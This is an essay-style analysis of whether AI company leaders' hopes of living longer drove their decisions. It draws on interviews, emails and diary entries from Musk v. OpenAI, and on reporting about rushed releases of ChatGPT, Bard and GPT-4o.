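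Brin disclosed in 2008 that he carries a gene mutation that greatly raises his chance of Parkinson's disease, which his mother had, and he has given large sums to research on it. He could benefit from a cure, as could millions of other people. His giving is an ordinary response to the risk of a specific illness, and it doesn't show that he expects AI to make him live for centuries.

Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, a paediatrician, pledged $3 billion in 2016 towards curing, preventing or managing all diseases by the end of the century. Zuckerberg would be 116 in 2100. The couple spoke of achieving the goal in their children's lifetime, and their first daughter was then less than a year old. This timescale suggests that he was thinking of other people, or of his reputation, rather than of his own lifespan. He has since said that AI may bring the goal much closer. If it does, he is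 more likely to benefit himself, but he said this nine years after the pledge, so it can't have prompted it.

### Elon Musk

Musk has argued that very long lives would be bad for society. "If we live for too long, I think it ossifies society," he said. His reason was that leaders would never die and nobody could replace them. He also said that he would "prefer to be dead" than live to 100 with dementia or as a burden (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says humans are ‘pre-programmed to die’ and longevity is ‘solvable’*). Only the remark about leaders is an objection to long life as such. Most people who want to live to 150 would agree with the remark about dementia, although it is often taken as opposition to life extension.

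In January 2026, Elon Musk, then 54, told the podcast host Peter Diamandis that ageing wasn't a particularly hard problem. "You're pre-programmed to die," he said, so changing the programme would let you live longer. He reasoned that since nobody has an old left arm and a young right one, some clock must keep the whole body in step, and that the clock must be obvious. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that researchers attribute this to several factors, including genes and hormones. *OpenAI 总裁布罗克曼：AI 或将能让死亡成为一种选择* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives a longer version of his remarks, in which he says he has always considered longer life, and even a degree of immortality, a solvable problem. On 30 October 2026 he added that an age of longevity was coming.

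These views are compatible, because a person may think something is easy and still think it unwise. Musk's "you" means anyone, and he didn't tell Diamandis that he wanted the treatment. He also said little about AI when he discussed ageing. The subject came up in a conversation about Neuralink, his brain-implant company, and he talked more about humanoid robots that would give everyone better medical care than the US president now receives. Tesla, which he runs, is developing such robots, so he had a financial interest in promoting them.

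Musk has not invested money in line with his words. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts him with billionaires who have invested millions in longevity startups. Determining whether his companies became less careful as he grew more hopeful would require comparing his conduct before and after that change.

### Employees

Researchers' opinions could matter as much as a leader's, because researchers can delay a model or refuse to work on it. The evidence about their hopes is mostly hearsay, such as Harris's account of people who felt they would "die either way" and the story of the AI researchers who took up smoking.

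That story comes from Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, which is not a frontier developer. According to Pplware, he said on the CBS programme Face the Nation in October 2026 that the excitement about AI and immortality was a mass psychosis. He was making fun of the people he described, so he had reason to choose a striking example.

If some AI researchers do smoke, their reasons may differ. Smoking does most of its harm decades later, so a researcher may think cigarettes have become safe if he is sure that AI will cure lung cancer by 2035, or sure that it will kill everybody by then. He may also be under stress and like smoking. A careful person who expects medicine to greatly extend his life would avoid cigarettes. Diamandis, who expects medicine to reach longevity escape velocity, advises people to avoid dying "of something stupid" before 2030, Pplware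 reports.

An employee's decision to stop saving for retirement would be just as hard to interpret, since he might expect everyone to become rich or everyone to die. Researchers could survey staff at several companies, asking how long they expect to live and why, and separately how much risk they would accept from a new model. If those who expected to live longest accepted the most risk, even among people of the same age who gave the same odds of disaster, the critics would have much stronger evidence than an anecdote.

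### How strong the evidence is

Of the eight leaders, only Altman has clearly said he hopes technology will save him from death, and his clearest statements date from 2016 and 2018. Amodei, Brockman, Hassabis, Page and Zuckerberg have spoken or acted in favour of longer or healthier lives for people in general, without singling out their own. Musk has called ageing solvable but hasn't said he wants to benefit from a solution. Brin has funded research on a disease he may develop.

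Altman may stand out partly because interviewers asked him. Döpfner asked him how old he would like to be, and Swisher asked him how he wanted to die. Most interviewers ask AI leaders about jobs, wars and cancer instead, so the other leaders' silence is weaker evidence than it would be if interviewers had asked them too.

The table shows where the main items fall on the ladder of evidence. None ranks above the second step, a costly personal act, because none is a private record from the time of a decision.

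| Leader | Words or act | Whose life | Grade | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | "I'd love that", on uploading brains (2016); expects his own upload (2018) | His own | Public remark | Survival hope, at that time |
| Altman | Nectome deposit (2018) | His own | Costly act, but small and refundable | Survival hope, weakly |
| Altman | $180 million for Retro (revealed 2023) | Everyone's, and partly his own | Costly act, but also an investment | Survival hope, concern for others or profit |
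| Altman | Progress "requires death" (2025) | His own and everyone's | Public remark | Counts somewhat against survival hope |
| Brockman | Death "becoming a choice" (2026) | People in general | Public remark | Fits every explanation |
| Amodei | Switch to biology after his father's death | Other patients' | Costly act | Concern for others |
| Amodei | Lifespan of 150 and "escape velocity" (2024) | Most people now alive | Public remark | Concern for others; shows he expects cures in time for himself |
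| Hassabis | AlphaFold and Isomorphic Labs | Patients in general | Acts at work, not personal ones | Concern for others, curiosity or profit |
| Page | Calico (2013) | People in general | Act with company money | Fits every explanation |
| Brin | Parkinson's research | His own and other patients' | Costly act | Wish to avoid one disease |
| Zuckerberg | $3 billion pledge (2016) | His children's generation | Costly act | Concern for others or legacy |
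| Musk | Long lives would ossify society (before 2026) | Society's | Public remark | Counts somewhat against survival hope |
| Musk | Ageing is solvable (2026) | People in general | Public remark | Fits every explanation |
| Unnamed researchers | Said to have taken up smoking | Their own | Anecdote, below the ladder | Hope or despair |

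## What private emails, diaries and testimony show

None of the evidence about how AI leaders view their own deaths comes from private records made at the time of a decision. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made public the largest collection of such records, in which the company's founders tell one another why they want to build AGI.

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years as a nonprofit. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to direct $150 billion to a charitable trust and undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026).

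Some of the founders' emails came out in court filings, and OpenAI published others in 2024 to defend itself. Brockman's diary stayed under seal, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted parts of it when she refused to decide the case without a trial, as the law blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported in January. OpenAI then published longer extracts. The court released more exhibits during the trial, which The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists.

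The three-week trial in Oakland ended on 18 May 2026. A nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal and that the jurors answered questions only about the time limit. The court therefore never ruled on whether the founders had acted dishonestly.

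### The quarrel between Page and Musk

Musk traces OpenAI's origin to an argument with Larry Page, once a close friend. He told the television host Tucker Carlson that Page did not take AI safety seriously enough and wanted to build a kind of digital god. The New York Times described the two men arguing at a party while other guests gathered to listen. Page said that people would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best one won. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "speciesist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life, which Musk later said was the last straw.

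Musk is the main source for this story, and none of these accounts comes from Page. The story portrays Musk as humanity's defender against a company he later competed with. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, dates the dispute to 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded.

If Page did say this, he had a reason to accept danger that does not depend on hoping to live longer himself. A person who thinks digital minds would be worthy successors would not see the end of humanity as a complete loss. Page may have hoped to merge with a machine himself, but in this account he was talking about people in general.

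Page's name does not appear in Musk's published emails to his co-founders, although several names are blacked out. The emails repeatedly mention Google's DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad if its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. The emails confirm that he feared Google's AI, but they do not show that his quarrel with Page caused that fear.

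### 2015 and 2016: an alternative to Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world.

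Altman's message makes the argument from competition in private, before OpenAI existed. Its opening is odd for someone who hoped AI would save his life, since such a person would hardly want to stop it. But Altman was writing to a rich man who feared AI and whose support he wanted. In 2016 he told The New Yorker that he would love to upload his brain. He may have held both views and chosen the one that suited his reader.

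In June Altman sent Musk a plan. A foundation would own the technology, and five people, including the two of them and Bill Gates, would decide how to use it for the good of the world. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Researchers could become rich, but their rewards would not depend on what they built. Altman thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest. He also had in mind a letter about regulating AI, but thought it should wait until the laboratory was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

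That autumn Altman proposed a safety board, with himself and Musk as its first members, as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. Musk answered that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. In November he wrote that AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence and that "action should follow belief", so he would have to publicly admit his involvement. The Verge's summaries of these exchanges cover rivals, power and safety, but not medicine.

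In January 2016, somebody whose name is blacked out warned Musk that publishing OpenAI's research might be dangerous. Sutskever accepted that openness could help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build an unsafe AI. Musk answered "Yup" when Sutskever said that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to AGI, but that sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes".

In this email a founder gives a motive for a specific decision, which puts the email on the fourth step of the ladder of evidence. The motive was the need to compete with richer companies for good researchers. Sutskever probably thought the danger was still remote, so the email does not show that he knowingly accepted a large risk.

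### 2017: one person's control of AGI

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that AGI would take far more computing power than they had expected. OpenAI says they all understood they would need billions of dollars a year, more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. That July, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that with the right hardware and algorithm they might have a chance of "waking up to AGI" in as little as four years, and that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years. He expected AI to master robotics, prove an unsolved theorem, win programming contests and hold convincing conversations within three years, but did not mention any cures.

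Sutskever evidently expected AGI within his lifetime, as survival hope requires, but he gives no sign here of expecting it to lengthen lives.

The founders then discussed a for-profit company. A draft ownership table gave Musk 51.2% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each, according to The Verge. In late August, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, sent Musk notes on what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. She described it as non-negotiable that no single person could have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company.

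On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". OpenAI (2024) published the email, and its version differs from the court's copy only in a few words about a promise not to poach staff. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he did not want such control, but the negotiations had convinced them that it mattered a great deal to him. They all feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so Sutskever and Brockman thought it foolish to build a company in which Musk could do the same.

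They were nearly as blunt with Altman. They did not understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him, because his stated reasons kept changing. They asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals. In his published reply, Altman said he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, which did not answer their questions. These two people worked closely with him and were still unsure what he wanted, though they suspected ambition rather than a fear of death. Outsiders have no better grounds for certainty about his motives.

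Sutskever and Brockman also criticised themselves for letting "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, which they said was why they had not challenged Musk over control sooner. This is about as strong as written evidence of a motive gets, because they named the motive and the decision it had affected, and admitted this to people who could use it against them.

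Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

The quarrel with Musk is evidence that the other founders were not mainly motivated by hope of a longer life. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that joining forces with him gave them the greatest chance of success, and he was also OpenAI's largest donor. If they had mainly wanted a cure for ageing as soon as possible, they should have accepted his terms, because the treatment would have reached them whoever ran the company. Instead, they risked losing him to prevent one man from controlling AGI. They may also have wanted power for themselves, or feared what Musk would do with his, but those motives also concern who controls AGI rather than how soon it arrives.

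#### Mars and Musk's children

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reports that Musk wanted to put his shares toward the $80 billion he said he needed to build a self-sustaining city on Mars. When the founders discussed who would succeed him, he surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI.

OpenAI wrote this account during the lawsuit, more than eight years after the conversations, so it deserves some caution. If it is accurate, Musk was planning for a time when he would be dead or retired, which fits a wish to leave something behind better than a hope of living for centuries. No one in these documents comes closer to discussing his own mortality.

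### Brockman's diary

Brockman wrote his diary for himself. Cohen writes in the Wall Street Journal article *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* that Brockman could not have imagined other people reading it. Yet lawyers spent two days of the trial taking him through its entries.

The most famous entry, from late summer 2017, shows Brockman thinking about both control and his own fortune. He wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026), quoting the judge's order, dates the words to September, while other reports say August. Tom's Hardware prints "what would take me" and includes another line, in which Brockman asks whether Musk is the "glorious leader" he would pick.

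Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026) reported that Brockman called becoming a billionaire a secondary motive but said "it definitely mattered". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that he testified in May 2026 that his OpenAI stake was worth almost $30 billion. His testimony is weaker evidence than the diary of what he wanted in 2017, because he gave it under questioning by an opponent. But admitting that money mattered was against his interest, so the admission is probably true.

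On 6 November 2017, Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He worried that he and Sutskever could not honestly promise Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit if they might change that three months later. He thought taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

Musk's lawyers quoted some of these lines as evidence of a secret plan. OpenAI responded by publishing more of the entry. The lawyers had quoted Brockman's conclusion that "we truly want the b-corp", a kind of for-profit company. OpenAI added his next remark, that he and Sutskever also wanted to get back to work. It also quoted him ranking a well-funded nonprofit as his second choice. The longer text makes him look more undecided, but he still says he wants Musk gone. OpenAI's version also leaves out parts of the entry.

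In the same entry, Brockman recorded Zilis as saying that Musk would not risk his own money or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman wondered, "then why not?" Musk would also have had a strong reason to put AGI ahead of Mars if he had expected it to save his life. In August, he had told his money manager to go on withholding a regular $5 million donation to OpenAI. But he may have doubted that OpenAI would succeed, so these choices are only weak evidence against his having hoped that AGI would extend his life.

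### Later messages

On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied with a long plan for expansion. He wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", referring to extinction rather than old age, and added that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race.

Brockman put these remarks under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool", and he said OpenAI needed to *communicate* this outlook. So he saw caution as useful for OpenAI's reputation. But he also asked for more work on safety and criticised other institutions for using it as a fig leaf, so he could have cared about both safety and reputation.

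In October 2022 Musk complained by text about OpenAI's valuation of $20 billion, calling it "a bait and switch". Altman answered that the company had needed the capital, that its structure still allowed it to give AGI to humanity, and that he owned no shares. He had asked Zilis for advice and shown her a draft before replying, so even this private text may have been carefully written to persuade.

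The following February, Altman told Musk that his public attacks hurt. Musk apologised for hurting him but wrote that "the fate of civilization is at stake", according to Fortune (2026).

### A tally of the reasons

The table covers 20 emails, notes and diary entries from May 2015 to December 2018. In each, a founder, or Zilis on the founders' behalf, gives a reason for a choice about starting, funding or running OpenAI. The table leaves out drafts meant for the public and messages about practical arrangements. A document can count under several headings. "Control" means who should have power over the company or its AI, "capital" means money for the work, and "own wealth" means money for the founders themselves. "Safety" means the danger that AI itself does serious harm.

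| Document | Rivals | Control | Capital | Own wealth | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman proposes an AI project, 25 May 2015 | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Altman's plan, 24 June 2015 | | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Altman and Musk on governance, October 2015 | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Musk on a name and his role, November 2015 | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Musk on pledging $1 billion, 22 November 2015 | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Sutskever on openness, 2 January 2016 | | | | | ✓ |
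| Musk on DeepMind's progress, 19 February 2016 | ✓ | | | | |
| Musk on pay and DeepMind, 22 February 2016 | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Musk to Neuralink colleagues, December 2016 | ✓ | | | | |
| Sutskever on the cost of AGI, 12 July 2017 | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Musk and Brockman on China, 21 July 2017 | ✓ | | | | |
| Zilis's notes, 28 August 2017 | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Brockman's diary, August or September 2017 | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
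| Notes of a call on a new company, September 2017 | | | | | ✓ |
| Musk on board seats, 13 September 2017 | | ✓ | | | |
| "Honest Thoughts", 20 September 2017 | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Brockman's diary, 6 November 2017 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Musk on Google's lead, 31 January 2018 | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Brockman's reply, 31 January 2018 | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Musk on raising billions, 26 December 2018 | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
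| **Total** | **12** | **10** | **8** | **3** | **6** |

The table has no columns for legacy, other people's health or the writer's own survival because they would be empty. Another reader might classify a few documents differently, for example by finding a legacy motive in Sutskever's hope of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". But no reasonable reclassification would make survival appear nearly as often as rivals or control.

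A wider search of the published emails and texts, the diary extracts, and The Verge's descriptions of exhibits up to January 2018 also found nothing about ageing, longer life or the writer's own death. The closest matches are Brockman's line about everyone dying and a joke by Musk that OpenAI's staff would want to kill him for hiring away a researcher. Medicine comes up once, when a New York Times employee asks Musk to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had praised an AI system for diagnosing skin cancer. Musk's reply was about the dangers of AI and did not mention medicine.

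### How much the silence counts

In 2016 and 2018, Altman talked to reporters about uploading his brain, but the emails from those years don't mention it. So a founder could hope that technology would save him from death without telling his co-founders, at least in any message that has become public. The other founders may also have had such a hope, but none of them used it as an argument in these documents.

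People rarely write that they are afraid of dying, especially in emails about chips and board seats, so the lack of any mention of a wish to live longer in the emails is weak evidence that the writers had none. Its absence from Brockman's diary is stronger evidence, because he was frank there about things that most people would hide. He wrote about wanting a billion dollars, about possibly deceiving a colleague, and about showing Musk that he and Sutskever could outperform him at raising money. Having written all this, he had little reason to conceal an ordinary wish to live longer.

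But the public has seen only extracts, which lawyers chose for a dispute about money and control, so it is unsurprising that those two subjects fill the tally. In an example with invented numbers, there is a 50% chance that hope of survival drove Brockman. He has a 30% chance of mentioning that hope in his full diary if it drove him, and a 2% chance if it did not. Finding no mention in the full diary would lower the 50% to about 42%. Finding none in the extracts would lower it to only about 49% if lawyers had a one-in-five chance of publishing such a passage, or to about 44% if they had a four-in-five chance.

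The higher chance of publication may be closer to the truth, because Musk's lawyers wanted to show that the founders had used a charity for their own benefit, and a passage about living for ever would have embarrassed Brockman in front of a jury. However, the lawyers already had a line about a billion dollars, so they had little need for one about immortality.

The silence about other people's health deserves more weight. OpenAI had good reason to publish any private email in which a founder hoped to cure cancer, because it would have helped show that the founders cared about their mission. The extracts it chose to publish in 2024 and 2026 include no such email. This gives some support to the suspicion that the founders started talking about cures later, to appeal to the public. However, they often wrote about benefiting humanity, and may have assumed that this included better medicine. They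 also had little reason to argue about a cure for cancer in 2017, when their AI was playing video games.

The papers also come mostly from Altman, Brockman, Musk and Sutskever. The tally includes nothing by Hassabis, Amodei or Zuckerberg, so it can't support conclusions about them. Three of the four men whose papers dominate the tally were about 30 in 2017. According to the earlier calculations, healthy people of that age have little selfish reason to hurry, so their silence is weak evidence of what they, or older leaders, might think as death gets closer.

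Most of the documents also concern who would own OpenAI and how to pay for it. They predate ChatGPT by years and, apart from the proposed safety board and the exchange about openness, contain little about how much danger the founders would accept. Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, have testified about the board's removal of Altman in November 2023, but the tally does not include their testimony. The board said publicly at the time that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, a complaint about trust rather than his hopes for a longer life.

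## Decisions on when to release

Most of the founders' private papers predate ChatGPT, so they can't show why a company released a particular model when it did. The best evidence for that comes from employees who talked to reporters, usually anonymously, and from the companies' statements.

### Claude and ChatGPT

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a startup of about 50 people, finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He knew that releasing it could make the company rich and famous, but he held it back for more safety tests. He wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*. On a podcast in February 2026 he gave the same reason and called the decision "very commercially expensive", as Tech Newsday's *Amodei says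 Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reported.

Amodei gave both explanations after the event, when a reputation for caution had become valuable to Anthropic. Nobody has published a message from 2022 in which he gives his reason. His later conduct fits the reason he gave, because Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had already started the race he had hoped to avoid. But a small company that wasn't ready in 2022 might have launched at the same time.

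Money and ambition both favoured an early release, so neither explains why Amodei waited. He compared his choice to a prisoner's dilemma. Concern for other people explains the delay best. The hope of a longer life is also compatible with the delay, since a man of 39 loses almost nothing by waiting a few months and may be safer as a result.

Amodei's restraint did not prevent the race, because OpenAI heard about his chatbot anyway. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that rumours of Anthropic's project prompted Altman, in mid-November 2022, to tell staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One recalled a sudden feeling that "we got to ship this in two weeks" (Reuters, republished by Inside Retail in June 2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Its officials had earlier considered launching an assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, so the rumours may have brought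 the launch forward by more than three months.

Accounts differ on who decided when to release. The Verge (2024) reported that John Schulman, a co-founder who had been working on a chat interface, made the final decision two weeks before the end of November, and that his team cancelled their Thanksgiving plans. Altman may have demanded speed while Schulman judged that the product was ready. If the decision was Schulman's, Altman's hopes of a longer life matter less.

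Altman also seems to have already favoured a launch when the final sprint began. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told CNBC that the executives spent an entire meeting debating whether to release ChatGPT, and that Altman was a big proponent of "just trying it". According to OODA Loop, which relayed the interview, some of the others doubted that it was right or worth their time. The rumours may therefore have settled an argument that Altman was already making. OpenAI's board apparently took no part in the decision, since Fortune (2024) listed being left out of the release among the board's reasons for losing trust in Altman.

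Altman gave a different explanation in public. In launch-day posts that Willison (2025) quotes, he wrote that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal" and called ChatGPT an early demo and a research release. He may have believed this, but it doesn't explain the hurry. The rumours explain it, and the four people who reported them had no obvious reason to invent them. None of these accounts mentions a hope of cures.

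OpenAI allowed six months to test GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. If those six months ended at the release, OpenAI was still testing GPT-4 when it rushed out ChatGPT, which ran on an older and weaker model. Altman had the same hopes for his own life in both cases. A leader in a hurry for cures would have had more reason to rush GPT-4, while one who feared a rival's chatbot would rush ChatGPT.

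### Google's "code red"

Google had led AI research for years, but ChatGPT caught it off guard (Fortune, 2025). Google's senior leaders issued a "code red" in December 2022 to speed up its AI products, and the company opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public the following March. Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, attributes the hurry at least partly to ChatGPT and its integration with Microsoft's Bing search engine.

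Some Google employees objected to launching Bard. One wrote "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in an internal group, where about 7,000 colleagues saw the message. Another asked Bard how to land a plane and how to scuba dive, and concluded that its advice could get people hurt. Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on AI governance, reportedly overruled her own team's risk evaluation shortly before the launch, according to PC Gamer's *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot*.

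Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, acknowledged to staff that the company was still at an early stage and that "things will go wrong" as more people tried Bard. Fortune (2023) reported that about 80,000 people had already tested it. SiliconANGLE (2023) added that ChatGPT and Bing also stated falsehoods confidently. The reports of overruled warnings all go back to Bloomberg, so they count as one piece of evidence.

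The timing is evidence against the hope of living longer as the reason for this launch. Google founded Calico in 2013, so any hope its founders had of using technology to live longer was probably nearly ten years old when Google began to hurry in December 2022. The release of ChatGPT only days or weeks earlier can explain why Google hurried then, but such a long-held hope can't by itself.

### GPT-4o, step by step

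Outsiders can follow OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 more closely than any other release. The main source is a Washington Post investigation from that summer, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people told the Post that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that some safety staff felt pressure to rush a new set of tests to meet it. The tests were part of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for checking whether a model could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon.

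Three other sources fill in parts of the timetable. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model, gives dates for the outside testers' work. Beebom summarises a later Wall Street Journal account of the final tests, and Mann, in *Looks like Google tried to one-up OpenAI*, describes the hour before the launch. The table combines them and shows whether the accounts of each step mention a rival's date, a launch date OpenAI had set itself, or a hope of cures.

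| When, in 2024 | What happened | Rival's date? | OpenAI's launch date? | Hope of cures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Outside testers start to probe unfinished versions of the model | No | No | No |
| April | A member of the preparedness team sees that time will be short. He agrees a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders: if the tests find anything alarming, OpenAI will launch an earlier version that the team has already tested | No | Yes | No |
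| A few weeks before launch | The team begins rehearsals and books human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars | No | Yes | No |
| Before the final tests | OpenAI invites staff to a party to celebrate the launch | No | Yes | No |
| Final tests (exact days unknown) | The team finishes in a week, according to the Post, or nine days, according to the Journal. Researchers work up to 20 hours a day | Yes: Google's conference on 14 May | Yes | No |
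| 13 May | Google posts a video of its own AI assistant about 30 minutes before OpenAI's livestream. OpenAI then presents GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | No |
| 14 May | Google's conference opens, and OpenAI announces that Sutskever is leaving | Yes | Already met | No |

OpenAI set the launch date first, and the staff had to fit the tests around it. One of them complained to the Post that the company had arranged the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with Sutskever, resigned within days and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI denied cutting corners. The member of the preparedness team who described the fallback plan said a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that OpenAI had squeezed the schedule and shouldn't do so again.

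Testing extended beyond the squeezed week, as outside testers had worked on various versions for about ten weeks before the launch and continued until late June. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass the final tests, so they were objecting to a rushed procedure rather than to the release of a model they thought would cause a disaster. OpenAI published the full safety report on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch.

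OpenAI said the update would give free users features previously limited to paying customers, such as web search and spoken answers. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2024) noted that it came just before Google's conference and that several companies now claimed to match GPT-4. According to the Journal, Altman wanted the model out before the conference.

Families of people who killed themselves after long conversations with ChatGPT have sued OpenAI and Altman. Complaints from November 2025 allege that Altman learned of Google's plans for 14 May and ordered GPT-4o to be launched the day before, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. An earlier suit claimed that the new deadline "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026) alleges that Altman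 personally overruled his safety team.

These are claims by people seeking damages. At least two of the complaints repeat the Post's quotation about the party, so they partly repeat the earlier reporting rather than confirm it. The Post did not report that Altman had overruled anyone, and the preparedness team's representative told the paper that top executives fully supported the team. If the lawsuits force OpenAI to hand over a message in which Altman moves the launch because of Google, that message would be on the fourth step of the ladder of evidence.

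Even without such a message, the timing is evidence of rivalry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI could have chosen any of 40 working days that spring. If it had ignored Google, it would have had about a 1 in 40 chance of picking the day before Google's conference. If it had wanted to upstage Google, the chance might have been 1 in 2, which is 20 times higher. May is a popular month for technology launches, which weakens the argument somewhat, but the timing and the Journal's sources together make rivalry a convincing explanation.

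The hope of living longer is a poor explanation for the release date. Altman had just turned 39, and by the death rate used earlier for a healthy man of about 40, he had roughly one chance in 21,000 of dying in any given week. Even if another week of tests had delayed a cure for ageing by a week, it would barely have reduced his chance of living to benefit from it. It is also hard to see how delaying a voice assistant by a week would have slowed medical progress at all.

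### Shorter tests and a "final race"

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the practice "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious, City AM reported. When the publication Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework. The Financial Times' sources blamed no single person, so their accounts are evidence of the company's habits more than of one leader's decision.

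Competition could explain the drop in testing time from six months to a few days. OpenAI had a clear lead when it was testing GPT-4, but by 2025 it had several close rivals. Altman was only two years older, and his risk of dying had hardly changed. A calculating person who hoped to live for centuries would have lengthened the tests as the models became more powerful, because he would have had more to lose. The comparison may exaggerate the change, though, because OpenAI was releasing models more often by 2025, and a small upgrade may need less testing than a new generation.

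In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote to the staff who worked on Gemini, Google's main AI model, that "competition has accelerated immensely and the final race to A.G.I. is afoot", according to 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’*. He thought Google could win if it would "turbocharge our efforts". He called 60 hours a week the sweet spot for productivity and asked people to come to the office at least every weekday. The Verge published the whole memo in its newsletter *Google’s co-founder tells AI staff to stop “building nanny products”*. The title quotes Brin's complaint about products that protect users too much, the part of the memo that bears most clearly on safety.

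Brin wrote the memo for colleagues, but he sent it to hundreds of people to get them to work harder. Rivalry is an obvious motivation to offer them, whatever his own deeper motives. The memo also set no release date. It shows how one of Google's founders wanted his staff to think about their work, but it is only indirect evidence of why Google released anything.

His own return to work had another cause, possibly boredom and the wish to be useful. He had stepped back from daily work in late 2019 and later said that he felt himself "spiraling" in retirement. Fortune (2026) reported that he began going into the office when it reopened. Competition with OpenAI may have given him something to do.

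Brin's inherited risk of Parkinson's disease gives him a specific reason to want medical progress, so his case is an interesting test of whether hopes of a longer life influence AI developers. He had known about the risk for more than ten years when he retired in 2019, so it evidently wasn't enough on its own to keep him working on AI. He may have had no reason to expect AI to help him in 2019 and good reason by 2023, but his public explanation and the quoted parts of his memo mention other things.

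Altman issued a "code red" in late 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had impressed users. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* reports that he told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and paused other projects, including advertising, shopping tools and AI agents for health. If Altman had been impatient for medical progress, he might have spared the health agents. But the pause is weak evidence, because an agent that answers patients' questions is a long way from a cure for ageing.

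### Why launch dates can't settle the larger question

All of this is compatible with the survival view. A leader may have decided to build AGI because he hoped to live longer, and every later launch may serve that purpose by bringing in users and money to pay for the computing power that might lead to a cure. He would have no reason to mention that hope in a meeting about release dates.

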